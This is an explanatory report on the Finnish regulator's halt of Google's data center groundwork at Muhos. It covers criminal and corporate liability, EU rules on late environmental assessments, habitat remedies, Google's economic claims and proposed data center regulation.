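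LVV wants to control Tuike's future work, and it can ask the company to stop without showing that anyone was careless. The police are investigating what people have already done, and a criminal conviction requires proof of fault beyond reasonable doubt. Tuike's cooperation since October might help it in any sentencing, but would not remove liability for any offence committed in August.

The two cases also depend on different laws. LVV based the halt on its view that the EIA should come before the preparatory work, while the police have so far focused on ditches and water. Ditching without a required permit could still be an offence even if a court rejected LVV's reading of the EIA Act. If the police found no crime, the assessments would remain unfinished and LVV could still object to further work.

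The cases do share evidence. Tuike's monitoring results, its account of the nine kilometers of ditches and its letters to LVV could be relevant to the police investigation. Finnish law protects suspects from having to incriminate themselves, so if LVV used the threat of a conditional fine to obtain information about the same events, the defense might contest the use of that information in a criminal trial.

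### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Impairment of the environment is in chapter 48 of Finland's Criminal Code. For polluting discharges, the prosecutor would broadly need to prove three things:

1. Someone released a substance into the environment unlawfully, for example without a required permit.
2. The act was likely to pollute the environment or cause similar harm, or to endanger health.
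3. The person acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

The offence also covers altering the environment in breach of certain laws, including the Water Act, if the change is likely to be as serious as pollution. That provision could matter at Muhos if investigators find it easier to prove unlawful ditching than to trace sediment from a particular ditch to the river.

The prosecutor only has to show that the act was of a kind likely to cause lasting damage to the river, not that it did. Tolvanen's view that the effects were local could still help the defense, because a court must distinguish pollution from minor or passing changes. Measurements of sediment, metals and acidity would be much more useful evidence than photographs of brown water.

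If Tuike needed a Water Act permit and dug without one, it would be fairly easy to prove that the digging was unlawful. The company could argue that the ditches were too small or harmless to require a permit. The muddy discharges and signs of acidification weaken that argument, but investigators still have to show that the ditches caused them.

Gross negligence may be the hardest point to prove. The strongest evidence against Tuike is probably the written advice about black shale from November 2025. If Tuike dug kilometers of ditches without doing the recommended studies, it would have trouble arguing that acid runoff was unforeseeable. However, Tuike may have taken samples that it did not publish, so police would need to establish what it had studied by the time it started digging.

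However, people at the site told the municipality about the stormwater problem, and Tuike gave LVV the monitoring results that suggested acidification. Neither action looks like an attempt to hide what was happening. Asking for help after the rain could persuade a court that the people involved were careless rather than reckless, though it does not excuse poor preparation.

The messages in which people at Google worried about delay may or may not be evidence of negligence, depending on which official guidance they meant. If staff put off water protection to save time, the messages could support a finding of gross negligence. If they were discussing the general length of the EIA, the messages would be of little help in deciding who was at fault for the ditches.

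### Penalties and the corporate fine

The Criminal Code grades environmental offences by fault and seriousness. When the felling began in March 2026, the main penalties were as follows:

| Offence | When it applies | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental infraction | The harm or danger is minor | Six months in prison |
| Negligent impairment | Negligence was not gross, but the case is still serious | One year in prison |
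| Impairment of the environment | Intent or gross negligence | Two years in prison |
| Aggravated impairment | Especially serious harm or other aggravating circumstances | Six years in prison |

A court can impose a fine instead of prison for any of these offences except the aggravated one, which carries a minimum sentence of four months. The police are investigating the ordinary offence, but a prosecutor can choose another charge after seeing the evidence.

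Only a person can go to prison, but a court can also impose a corporate fine (*yhteisösakko*) on Tuike. The prosecutor would have to show that someone in the company's management took part in the offence or allowed it, or that the company did not take the care needed to prevent it. Tuike could be fined even if the offender was a contractor working for it. The court can also impose the fine if investigators cannot identify the offender, which helps prosecutors on a large site where several firms may have worked on the same ditch.

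The ordinary corporate fine in Finland has long ranged from €850 to €850,000. Even the maximum would be less than 0.01 percent of the €13 billion Google plans to invest. Delays, permit problems and damage to its reputation are greater risks for the company.

The EU's environmental crime directive, adopted in 2024, requires much heavier maximum penalties. Member states had until 21 May 2026 to change their laws. The most serious groups of offences include unlawful discharges that cause or are likely to cause substantial damage to water. For companies that commit these offences, the maximum fine must be at least 5 percent of worldwide turnover or €40 million. For individuals who commit them intentionally, the maximum prison term must generally be at least five years, and at least eight if they destroy an ecosystem of considerable size or value or cause widespread damage to it that is irreversible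 or long-lasting.

The directive also covers people who, without the required consent, carry out a project subject to EU assessment law, if this causes or is likely to cause substantial environmental damage. This resembles LVV's complaint about Muhos, but an unfinished EIA is not enough by itself. The prosecutor would have to show that the work needed consent and that substantial damage was at least likely. Tuike says the preparatory work needed no permit.

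A directive cannot by itself increase criminal liability. A Finnish court applies the criminal law in force at the time of the act, unless a later law is more lenient. The old limit of €850,000 therefore applies to anything Tuike did in March. The discharges reported in August came after the EU deadline, but a court could apply a higher limit to them only if Finland's new provisions were already in force. Police will need to find out when crews dug each ditch and how long the muddy water kept flowing.

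The maximum fine could also depend heavily on how Finland measures turnover. The directive refers to the worldwide turnover of the legal person, and the legal person under investigation is Tuike. If a court counted only the subsidiary's revenue, 5 percent could be far less than €40 million. A fixed maximum would avoid that problem, although a court could still impose a much lower fine.

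## What an assessment can still decide after the land is cleared

An assessment compares a project and its alternatives with each other and with a baseline, which is the state of the area and how it would probably develop if nobody built there. In its November 2025 statement on Muhos, Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus called the description of the area's current state the starting point for choosing which effects to study and judging how serious they are. Forest still covered most of the site then, but when Tuike files its report, the current state will include 330 hectares of felled land.

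If Tuike used the cleared land as its baseline, the data center would seem to destroy hardly any habitat, and a few rows of trees around the buildings would count as an improvement. The company therefore has to measure the project's effects against the forest of early March 2026, whose condition its consultants must now reconstruct.

The reconstruction of the forest should account for the felling an ordinary owner would have done over time. If that owner clear-felled each stand at about 90 years, they would fell and replant roughly six hectares of the 571-hectare project area a year. At that pace, it would take about half a century to fell the 330 hectares that Tuike cleared in roughly half a year.

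The option of not building (the zero option) has also changed. In 2025 it would have left the forest alone, but now it would leave a damaged site that someone has to repair. The assessment report should cover both versions, the original to show how much damage the project has already done and the current one to show what refusing it would still achieve.

### How much the clearing has already decided

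The early work at Muhos has already narrowed the alternatives for the forest, as LVV warned it could. The habitat on the felled land is gone, so building the server halls one at a time would no longer save any trees there.

Some losses may never appear in the assessment report. One resident told the ELY Centre that the planned water pipe would cross an age-old display ground of the capercaillie, a large forest grouse. If the display ground was in the felled area, a survey in 2027 cannot confirm that it existed.

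Google has also spent money on felling trees, digging ditches and building roads. That money should not affect the decision, since it is spent whether or not the data centers are built. In practice, though, a project is harder to refuse on cleared land than in a standing forest, because refusal seems to protect little.

Most of the data center's lifetime effects have not begun. Felling trees did not settle whether Tuike cools the servers with river water or air. The company can still move the water intake, power lines and generators, and change the height and lighting of the buildings. Noise matters a good deal because 18 permanent homes and 15 holiday homes are within a kilometer of the project area. About 240 hectares of the project area, or 42 percent, are outside the felling Google has reported.

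The plan has changed substantially before. Sweco's *Metsäpeuraraportti* (2024), an engineering consultancy's survey of wild forest reindeer, covered 1,034 hectares and a data center of up to 26 units. Ten months later, Tuike's assessment programme described nine buildings on 571 hectares. A unit may not be the same as a building, but the area shrank by almost half, so the layout can change a lot at the planning stage.

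The assessment can still serve most of its purpose for the river and the neighbors, but for the felled forest it can mainly establish what was lost and what Tuike should do about it.

### The surveys made before the felling

Tuike does not have to reconstruct the forest from nothing, because consultants surveyed it in 2024 and 2025.

| Subject | Work before the felling | Value as a baseline |
|---|---|---|
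| Vegetation and habitats | Eight person-days in June 2024 | Good |
| Breeding birds | Nine field days in 2024, plus separate surveys of owls, grouse and birds of prey | Fair, but weak for grouse |
| Moor frog | Eight person-days in 2024 and 2025 | Good for the one known site |
| Bats | Six nights in 2024 and 2025 | Fair |
| Lynx | Snow tracks and a habitat model in 2024 | Weak |

The vegetation survey, *Kasvillisuus- ja luontotyyppiselvitys 2024* (Heikkinen 2025), is the most useful. It describes mostly middle-aged, managed pine forest with little dead wood and no old natural stands. The surveyors found no threatened plants and no habitat types protected by the Nature Conservation Act. Each person covered about 130 hectares per day, a pace that allowed them to identify mires and older stands but not to list every species.

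These findings help Google because they show that its contractors did not clear a wilderness. But Heikkinen marked 31 noteworthy sites, mostly near the edges of the survey area, and recommended sparing them from felling and building where possible. The ELY Centre counted 13 such sites in the smaller project area. Comparing a map of those sites with a map of the felling would be a simple way to test Google's claim that it protected valuable habitats.

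The animal surveys have a gap that matters more now than it did in 2025. Tuike's programme had no maps of where the surveyors had looked for frogs, bats and several other species, so Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus could not tell whether they had checked every suitable place. Tuike can still publish the maps, but if they show that the surveyors missed a stand that has since been cleared, nobody can survey it now. The Natural Resources Institute had also warned that a single year of grouse data is prone to chance variation. Surveyors would usually count again the next spring, but that won't help where the trees are gone.

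Other records can partly show what the forest was like before it was cleared. The 2024 survey used aerial photographs from 2022 and national forest data from 2021, but owners had felled parts of the area since then. Modern harvesting machines usually log the species, size and location of each tree they cut, so Tuike's contractors may hold the best description of the forest they removed. These logs would work well for estimating the lost carbon, but they wouldn't show whether grouse had lived there.

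Where the felling has made a question impossible to answer, LVV should assume the worst plausible answer. Otherwise Tuike would benefit from having destroyed the evidence, even if unintentionally. The ELY Centre had already told the company to assess construction by its greatest possible effects.

### What EU courts require when the assessment comes late

*Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2008), the ruling on the Derrybrien wind farm, also dealt with developers who build before getting permission. Irish law let them apply afterwards for "retention permission", which had the same effect as ordinary planning permission and did not require exceptional circumstances. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this broke EU law. A country may sometimes make an unlawful project lawful afterwards, but only as an exception and only if developers cannot use the procedure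 to get around the rules. The Court reasoned that if retention permission were routinely available, developers might not check whether their projects needed an assessment.

In 2017 the Court applied this to two Italian biogas plants, in *Comune di Corridonia and Others v Provincia di Macerata*. The Marche region had approved them in 2012 under legislation that later proved incompatible with the EU directive, and they were already running when the question of a late assessment arose. According to the Italian Ministry of the Environment (2017), the Court held that countries must "nullify the unlawful consequences" of a missing assessment, but may carry one out afterwards on two conditions. The developer must not be able to evade EU rules, as Landmark Chambers' *CJEU delivers judgment affirming the approach to regularisation of EIA development* explains, and the assessment must cover the plant's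 effects since its completion as well as its future effects.

Nothing is complete at Muhos, so the second condition does not literally apply, but the reasoning still does. If the assessment covered only future effects, the developer could keep the worst ones out of it by causing them before the assessment began.

Derrybrien also shows how long a remedy can take. In October 2003, during construction, a peat slide polluted a river and killed about 50,000 fish. After the 2008 judgment, Ireland and the European Commission negotiated until the end of 2017, partly over an Irish proposal for a retrospective assessment outside the statutory system, according to the parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2021). They did not agree, and the Commission went back to court.

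In *European Commission v Ireland* (2019), the Commission asked for a lump sum of at least €1.685 million and €12,264 a day. Agence Europe's *Ireland once again convicted of breaching EU rules on environmental impact assessment* reports that the Court imposed €5 million and €15,000 a day. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release (2019), Ireland's argument that the wind farm's consents had become final did not excuse it from remedying the missing assessment.

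A late assessment can still end in refusal, even for a finished project. The retrospective procedure for an Irish wind farm was under way by November 2021, according to the country's environment department (DECC 2021). Early in 2022 the planning appeals board refused consent, and the operator decided to close the wind farm, which had run since 2006.

Muhos is at a much earlier stage. The felling began while Tuike's assessment was under way, the plant is not finished, and no authority is known to have given the project final consent. LVV can therefore still complete the assessment before anyone decides on the main permits. The EU rules on late assessment matter mostly for the work already done.

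Tuike is in a weaker position than the Italian companies in another respect, because they had consents from a public authority, while Tuike relied on its own reading of the law and on what it says officials told it. Agence Europe's *Law extending life of 2 Belgian nuclear power plants* reports that, under the ruling on Belgium's Doel reactors, a country may temporarily keep the effects of an unassessed measure to prevent a serious threat to its electricity supply. Google could not use this narrow exception, because an unbuilt data center supplies no electricity.

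The duty to remedy a missing assessment falls on public authorities. At Derrybrien, the duty also applied to the operator, because the Irish state controlled the company. Tuike is a private company, so LVV and Muhos would have to act through Finnish law. ClientEarth's *Court of Justice comes down hard on persistent failures* notes that residents and environmental groups can use many of the Derrybrien principles against authorities in national courts, so an authority that did nothing could itself be challenged in court.

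### If the work destroyed a protected habitat

If the assessment finds that the work at Muhos destroyed a protected habitat, it will most likely be the moor frog's breeding site in the ponds. No one has publicly confirmed that the work harmed this site.

The only ponds Heikkinen listed inside the survey area were two flooded gravel pits, so the frogs probably breed in one or both. A gravel pit is not a protected habitat type, but the Nature Conservation Act protects the frog's breeding place even if it is man-made.

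LVV would first need evidence of whether moor frogs still use the ponds. The frogs breed in spring, soon after the ice melts, so surveyors could not check until about May 2027. If Tuike files its report before the new year, LVV's reasoned conclusion could be due before that survey. LVV could ask Tuike to complete the report after the survey, but would not have to wait if someone had plainly drained or filled the ponds.

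In its conclusion, LVV could find that the work destroyed the site, call the effect significant and describe what would repair it. Any obligation on Tuike would have to come from another decision, as follows:

| Remedy | Who could impose it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the ponds | LVV, under the Nature Conservation Act | LVV must show a breach of that Act |
| Replanting | Muhos, through its land use plan and permits; the Forest Centre if the land returns to forestry | Ordinary replanting duties do not apply to land cleared for building |
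| Compensation elsewhere | LVV in some cases; otherwise Tuike may offer it | Mostly voluntary outside Natura 2000 areas |
| Refusing the land use plan or building permits | Muhos | The municipality wants the project |
| Refusing environmental or water permits | LVV | Each permit covers only certain effects |
| Refusing the chemical safety permit | Tukes | The permit mainly concerns fires and accidents |

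Restoring the ponds would be the most direct remedy. LVV could order Tuike to block the ditches that drain them, restore the water level and keep machines away. Frogs might return within a few years if enough survived nearby, though the surrounding forest would take decades to regrow.

Replanting would do more for the landscape and for runoff than for the frogs. Google has said it will plant 130 hectares, but Tuike can't automatically count that as reducing the project's effects. Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus required Tuike to state in the report which mitigation measures it will definitely carry out. Where a measure is uncertain, Tuike has to assess the effects without it. Muhos could make the planting more certain by reserving the land for trees in its detailed plan.

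Compensation means improving nature in one place to make up for harm in another. The ELY Centre suggested that Tuike look into compensation for lost biodiversity and forest, but did not require it. The rules are stricter for Natura 2000 areas. The Sakatti mine in Lapland, for example, would damage such an area, and in October 2026 Lupa- ja valvontavirasto said that the mine's compensation plan needed more work. Räkäsuo, the nearest Natura area to the Muhos site, is outside the site, and Tuike's preliminary view was that the project would not affect Räkäsuo significantly.

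The EU's environmental liability directive of 2004 can also make a company repair damage to protected species and compensate for losses until the repair is complete. But the damage must significantly affect the species' conservation status, and the moor frog is common in Finland, so losing one breeding site would probably not be enough.

Refusing permits would be the heaviest remedy, but an authority can't refuse a permit to punish the felling. It has to find that the project itself fails the conditions for the permit. The loss of a frog pond is a poor reason to refuse a permit for backup generators, but a much better reason to reject a land use plan that puts a server hall on the pond. Much therefore depends on the municipality of Muhos. Koskela (2026), in *Ympäristöjuristi*, reported an environmental lawyer's view that the municipality had given in to pressure from Google and might have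 acted unlawfully. Kallio (2026), in *Muhos yrittää ottaa Google-jupakasta opiksi*, reported that the municipality said supervision was LVV's responsibility.

The lawyer also warned of an environmental disaster with nobody responsible. That is overstated for the frog pond, because LVV could order repairs there. The warning is more reasonable for the ordinary forest, because no single authority clearly has the power to make Tuike restore it while the building plans are still active.

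Someone entitled to appeal against a permit can also argue in court that the assessment behind it was inadequate. They would have an obvious argument if the report treated the felled land as the baseline, so Tuike has its own reasons to describe the lost forest properly.

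## The argument over investment and environmental review

The Finnish government wanted Google's data centers long before the halt. When the government approved the land sale in Muhos and Kajaani, Prime Minister Petteri Orpo said the deal showed that Finland was "an attractive and safe country for investments", according to Pulpapernews' *Finland approves sale of land areas to Google*. In Google's announcement of September 2026, Orpo said that attracting more investment "remains a top priority". A month later, the state agency LVV asked Google to stop groundwork at two of its four sites. Finns have since argued about whether the country can enforce its environmental law strictly and still attract investors.

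### The case for speed

The argument for speed is that Finland competes with other countries for investment. A company like Google can build in many countries, and it wants new capacity soon because demand for its services is growing. Delay costs it money and makes other countries more attractive. On this view, since the investment would bring Finland jobs and tax revenue, the authorities should hold it up only to prevent serious harm.

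Finland competes for these projects, but has advantages that other countries can't easily copy. Even a critic, Ohisalo (2026), lists the cool climate, nearby water, strong grid and cheap renewable energy in *Datakeskus, sinun(kin) takapihallesi?*. *Meet the data center capital of Europe* (Hong, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and TikTok have together committed more than $30.2 billion to the country. The EU directive on environmental assessment applies in every member state, so Google could not escape it by moving to Sweden, though the authorities there might act faster.

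The host municipalities care most about the gains. In Google's announcement, Muhos's manager, Kimmo Hinno, said the project strengthened the municipality's position as a place for growth and innovation. Kajaani's mayor, Joni Partanen, called the region "an emerging leader in sustainable digital infrastructure". Both spoke before the halt and in the investor's press release, so their statements are poor evidence of how they would weigh a delay against building before the assessment is finished.

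### Where Google's job figures come from

Google expects its plan to support more than 37,000 jobs across Finland in 2027 and 2028 and to add an average of €3.6 billion a year to GDP. About 16,000 of those jobs would be in construction. Once the data centers are running, Google expects them to support 7,000 jobs a year, with average wages 24 percent above the Finnish median.

Google did not name the study or model behind these numbers, but it described the 7,000 jobs as including on-site staff, suppliers, and the shops and restaurants where all these people spend their wages. That matches the method Copenhagen Economics used in an older study of Google's European data centers, which added up three effects:

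- **Direct:** the jobs and output that come from Google's own spending.
- **Indirect:** the jobs at its suppliers, and at their suppliers in turn.
- **Induced:** the jobs that exist because workers in both groups spend their pay.

Economists usually calculate the last two with input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. If a builder spends a million euros on concrete, they use the table to estimate the typical spending on cement, trucking and electricity behind it, and then the number of workers that spending supports. The result is a gross count, so it includes an electrician who would otherwise have wired a hospital. It is therefore closest to the number of new jobs when many builders are out of work.

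Google's GDP and jobs figures are at least consistent with each other. Dividing €3.6 billion by 37,000 jobs gives about €97,000 per job, close to Finland's average GDP per worker. This also suggests that the 37,000 is a yearly average rather than a two-year total.

The GDP figure is harder to reconcile with an estimate from Finland's Ministry of Finance. The ministry expects 20 to 30 percent of the €13 billion, or €2.6 to €3.9 billion, to go to Finnish production, with some further multiplier effects, according to Demokraatti's *VM:ltä arvio Googlen miljardeista* (2026). Ministry official Janne Huovari said most of the money would go to equipment that nobody makes in Finland. Finland's Industrial Union put equipment at about 55 to 70 percent of the cost of earlier data centers.

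Google's estimate comes to €7.2 billion of GDP over two years. To reach that total, each euro of Finnish production in the ministry's range would have to generate between €1.85 and €2.77 of GDP. The real multiplier would have to be even higher, because some of that production uses imported materials, which don't count toward GDP. Google may have included spending outside the €13 billion, such as Fortum's work on the Loviisa nuclear plant, but if it didn't, its figure looks too high.

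Other estimates for Finnish data centers help to put the job numbers in proportion.

| Estimate | During construction | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| Google's four sites, 2026 | More than 37,000 jobs | 7,000 jobs, including suppliers and local services |
| Google's Hamina expansion, 2024 | About 4,190 jobs a year | 100 more full-time jobs on the campus |
| Microsoft's Finnish data centers, 2026 | 12,650 construction-related jobs | 725 jobs in 2028 |

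Business Finland's *Google announced an expansion of its Hamina data center* attributes the construction jobs estimate for Hamina to the consultancy Deloitte. The estimate consists of about 1,900 direct, 1,650 indirect and 640 induced jobs, so more than half were outside the project itself. Google put the cost of that expansion at €1 billion. Google's 2026 estimate is about a third lower per euro invested than Deloitte's, perhaps because AI servers take up more of the budget and come from abroad.

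Microsoft's job figures (Microsoft, 2026) seem to use a different unit. The company expects €685 million in labor income from the 12,650 jobs between 2026 and 2028, or about €54,000 per job. That is roughly one year's pay, so Microsoft probably counted each year of work as a separate job. If so, it would support about 4,200 jobs a year during construction, about six times as many as during operation, compared with about five times for Google.

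Hamina is the best guide to how many people will work at the new sites. About 400 people work there in full-time and contractor roles, and the 2024 expansion was to bring that to 500, after a total investment of more than €4.5 billion. At the same rate, €13 billion would create about 1,400 jobs on site, spread over four places. Roughly four out of five of Google's 7,000 operating jobs would then be off site, whether at a supplier in Helsinki or a café in Muhos.

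### What the host municipalities would get

Google has promised local communities €31 million over four years, which is less than 0.25% of the planned investment. It has set aside €10 million of that for research and innovation, and the rest averages about €1.3 million per municipality per year. The promised training includes AI courses for more than 4,400 workers and places for up to 100 students preparing for data center careers.

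Muhos probably has more to gain from its €26 million land use agreement with Tuike and from future property tax. Ohisalo accepts that a municipality in financial trouble has good reason to want such a project, but she objects that the same trouble makes it easy for a large company to win over local decision-makers, because a few million euros that Google would barely notice matter a great deal to them.

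Waste heat could benefit the area, but it needs a buyer. Google designed its heat recovery project at Hamina to cover 80 percent of the annual demand of the town's district heating network. The company says all its new European data centers will be ready for heat recovery, which means only that someone could connect them to a heating network. Otanmäki is a village well outside the city of Kajaani, so there are far fewer buildings to heat nearby than in Hamina. Ohisalo points out that companies need to agree well in advance with local energy companies on using the heat.

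### The case for strict review

Supporters of strict review appeal to the rule of law. They argue that an EIA should come before any damage is done, and that making exceptions for large investors undermines the law. Equal enforcement also helps investors, in their view, because it lets them plan. They add that most of the people who live with the noise, traffic and muddy water do not earn the profits, so someone has to weigh their losses before work starts.

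After the halt, Environment Minister Sari Multala said that all companies in Finland, domestic or international, must comply with Finnish law, according to Xinhua. Her view that Google is ultimately responsible matters because contractors cut the trees and dug the ditches. Without that principle, Google could blame a local firm for following its instructions. Her statement was political, however, and a court would still have to decide who was liable for any particular breach.

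In September, Multala called Google's investments "very welcome" and praised them for benefiting other energy users as well. Her support for the investments is consistent with wanting Google to finish its EIA.

Ohisalo, a Green member of the European Parliament, argues that most of the jobs last only as long as construction and that the profits go abroad. Huovari at the Ministry of Finance also said that most of the money from running the services would leave the country. On a trip to Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's densest concentrations of data centers, Ohisalo was struck by how few people she saw near any of them. That is an impression from a visit, but the staffing at Hamina is consistent with it.

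She also blames weak supervision for allowing Google to fell 300 hectares of forest "illegally". No court has found the felling illegal, but her case for stricter supervision doesn't depend on that.

### Electricity prices and the electricity tax

Tax has been a bigger threat to Google's Finnish plans than environmental law. In spring 2025, the government decided to move data centers from the reduced electricity tax rate of 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour to the general rate of 2.24 cents, and Google reconsidered its northern projects. A data center drawing a steady 100 megawatts uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, so the change would cost it about €19 million a year.

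Wasara's opinion piece from October 2025, *Google's project is in the right country*, argued that unpredictable taxation worries large companies more than the level of the tax. This fits Google's decision to announce its largest single investment in Europe less than a year later, whatever tax rate it now expects to pay.

Households worry more about the price of electricity. Demokraatti's *Google* (2026) reports that Orpo promised at the September announcement that it would not rise, and that Google's contract with Fortum covers up to half of the Loviisa nuclear plant's capacity, which would be about 500 megawatts. Google's 629 megawatts of wind power might add about 200 megawatts on average, since the wind doesn't always blow.

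Together, these contracts would roughly cover Muhos if the local nature association's low estimate of its peak demand is right and the site runs at about 70 percent of that peak. They would not also cover Kajaani, Vaala and a larger Hamina. Loviisa already supplies Finnish homes and factories, so Google would add demand without adding much production in the near term, though its money would help keep the plant open past 2030. Orpo's promise may hold, but the contracts announced so far don't guarantee it.

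Heikki Vestman, a member of parliament from Orpo's own party, was less confident. In June 2026 he proposed a law requiring data centers to cover their electricity consumption by building or buying new production in Finland. He said that if data centers tie up existing production for years, Finnish homes and businesses will pay for the price rise. According to Demokraatti's *Lakialoite* (2026), more than 100 of the 200 members signed the bill, an extremely unusual number for a proposal from a single member and enough to send it to committee. Vestman took the idea from Ireland, where a similar rule has applied since the start of 2026.

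A rule like that would be hard to apply to Google's largest contract, which is for electricity from Loviisa. The plant is old, so its electricity is not new, but if it would otherwise close in 2030, Google could argue that everything generated there after that date should count as new.

### Whether the halt deters investors

The halt should deter other investors only if it harms companies that follow the rules. Under Tuike's 2025 timetable, the Kajaani assessment was due to end in early 2027. LVV mainly took away the time Google had gained by starting early, because a developer that waited for the assessment would have had no groundwork to stop in October 2026.

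Even a delay would cost Finland much less than the headline figures, because the investment would come later instead of disappearing. If the halt pushed the whole €13 billion plan back by six months, the cost would be about €170 million, based on Google's estimate of €7.2 billion in GDP and a discount rate of 5 percent a year. That is 2.4 percent of the GDP estimate, and it overstates the loss because LVV did not stop any work at Hamina.

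The electricity tax was a larger risk to Google than the halt. For a site with a peak demand of one gigawatt and average use of 60 percent of that, Google would pay about €115 million more a year at the general rate than at the reduced rate, for as long as the site operated. Google announced its plan despite not knowing which rate would apply, so it is unlikely to leave because work stops for one winter.

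Google's statements since the halt also suggest that it plans to stay. Rahko and Kallio (2026) reported in *Google keskeyttää työmaansa koko talveksi ja väittää yhä, ettei toiminut tahallaan väärin* that Google accepted that the sites would stand idle for the whole winter. The company later told The Guardian that it would "fully comply with LVV's requests", according to Stanciuc.

Google is not a typical investor, though, because it already owns the land and has signed a 22-year power contract. Leaving would cost it far more than it would cost a company still choosing between countries. Such a company might be put off by what happened in Muhos, where the law is unclear about when groundwork may begin, and the municipality said work could start but a national agency later said it should stop. This uncertainty is the best argument that the case could deter investment. It is a reason to make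 the rules clearer, since weakening environmental review would not resolve it.

The halt has hurt local contractors more immediately. A single phone call stopped felling that was already under way in Kainuu, the region around Kajaani, according to *Googlen yva-sekoilu iski Kainuuseen* (Huoviala, 2026). A small firm with loans on its machines can't wait out a winter as easily as Google can. Huoviala also described a contractor in Vaala who was waiting for work, but nobody had agreed on that work yet, so the contractor can't have lost it to the halt.

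Developers still seem interested in Finland. Ohisalo counts 20 planned data centers in March 2026 and 145 by the autumn. This sevenfold rise in about half a year probably reflects a broader definition of "planned" as well as real growth, and many of these projects will never be built. Most of the increase also came before the halt, so it shows how much interest there was beforehand but not how much remains.

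### Proposals for new rules

Most of the main proposals for regulating data centers predate the halt. The largest public campaign, a citizens' initiative called *Datakeskukset kuriin* ("Rein in the data centers"), gathered 10,000 names in less than a day in mid-September (KU, 2026). By 18 September it had passed 50,000, the number needed to bring an initiative before Parliament. Virtanen (2026), in *Kansalaisaloite datakeskusten sähkönkäytön rajoittamisesta etenee eduskuntaan*, traced the initiative to Google's €13 billion announcement.

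The initiative proposes conditions on connecting data centers to the grid and a new environmental fee, according to Ilkka-Pohjalainen's *Datakeskusten sääntelyä vaativa kansalaisaloite etenee eduskuntaan* (2026). The fee would compensate society and local communities for environmental damage and the use of resources. By late October more than 96,000 people had signed, Hong reported. More than half had signed by the day LVV first asked Tuike about the preparatory work, so the felling can explain only part of the support.

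Also on 18 September, Ville Skinnari, a Social Democratic member of parliament, proposed requiring an EIA for every data center of at least 50 megawatts. He argued that people need to know the effects before construction, since one center can use as much electricity as a large city (Demokraatti, *Ville Skinnarilta aloite*, 2026). The change would affect medium-sized projects. A 100-megawatt data center can stay below the present limit on generator fuel power, in which case it needs an EIA only if the authority decides so case by case.

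The government's own draft law concerns security. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment sent it out for comment on 4 June, with a deadline of 16 July (Valtioneuvosto, *Lakiluonnos ulkomaisten sijoitusten seurannasta ja lupamenettelyistä lausuntokierrokselle*, 2026). Foreign investors from any country would need permission for investments the law covers, including some new data centers. The National Emergency Supply Agency would handle the first stage of the permit process and the ministry the second (Uusitalo, *Hallitus ajaa datakeskushankkeita valvottaviksi*, 2026). An investor that went ahead without permission could face a financial penalty.

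Finland's security intelligence service supports the law, mainly because of the risk that states such as China and Russia could gain ownership of data centers. Business groups worry that the law defines foreign investors too broadly and that the bureaucracy will drive companies away, according to Demokraatti's *Eteläranta varoittaa* (2026). They were already warning about driving companies away in July, three months before LVV halted any groundwork.

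The halt gave protesters a clearer target. Organizers estimated that about 3,000 people demonstrated around the country on 7 November, half of them in Helsinki, where the march passed Google's office on its way to Parliament. Tiedonantaja's *Yli tuhat ihmistä marssi datakeskuksia vastaan* (2026) reported that the protesters wanted a freeze on data center projects until proper regulation was in place.

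| Proposal | Date | Would it have held back the clearing at Muhos? |
|---|---|---|
| New electricity production to match consumption | June 2026 | No |
| Permission for foreign investments | June 2026 | Perhaps, if Google had needed permission before starting |
| Grid conditions and an environmental fee | September 2026 | Probably not |
| Automatic EIA from 50 megawatts | September 2026 | No, because Muhos already needed one |
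| Freeze on data center projects | November 2026 | Yes, if it had been in force by March |

Of the options listed, only the freeze would certainly have kept the forest standing, but it would also stop developers who had done everything right. A much smaller change would be to amend the EIA Act to bar developers from clearing or excavating a site before the reasoned conclusion, except for soil surveys and other minor, reversible work. That would turn LVV's October request into a rule that investors could read before buying land.
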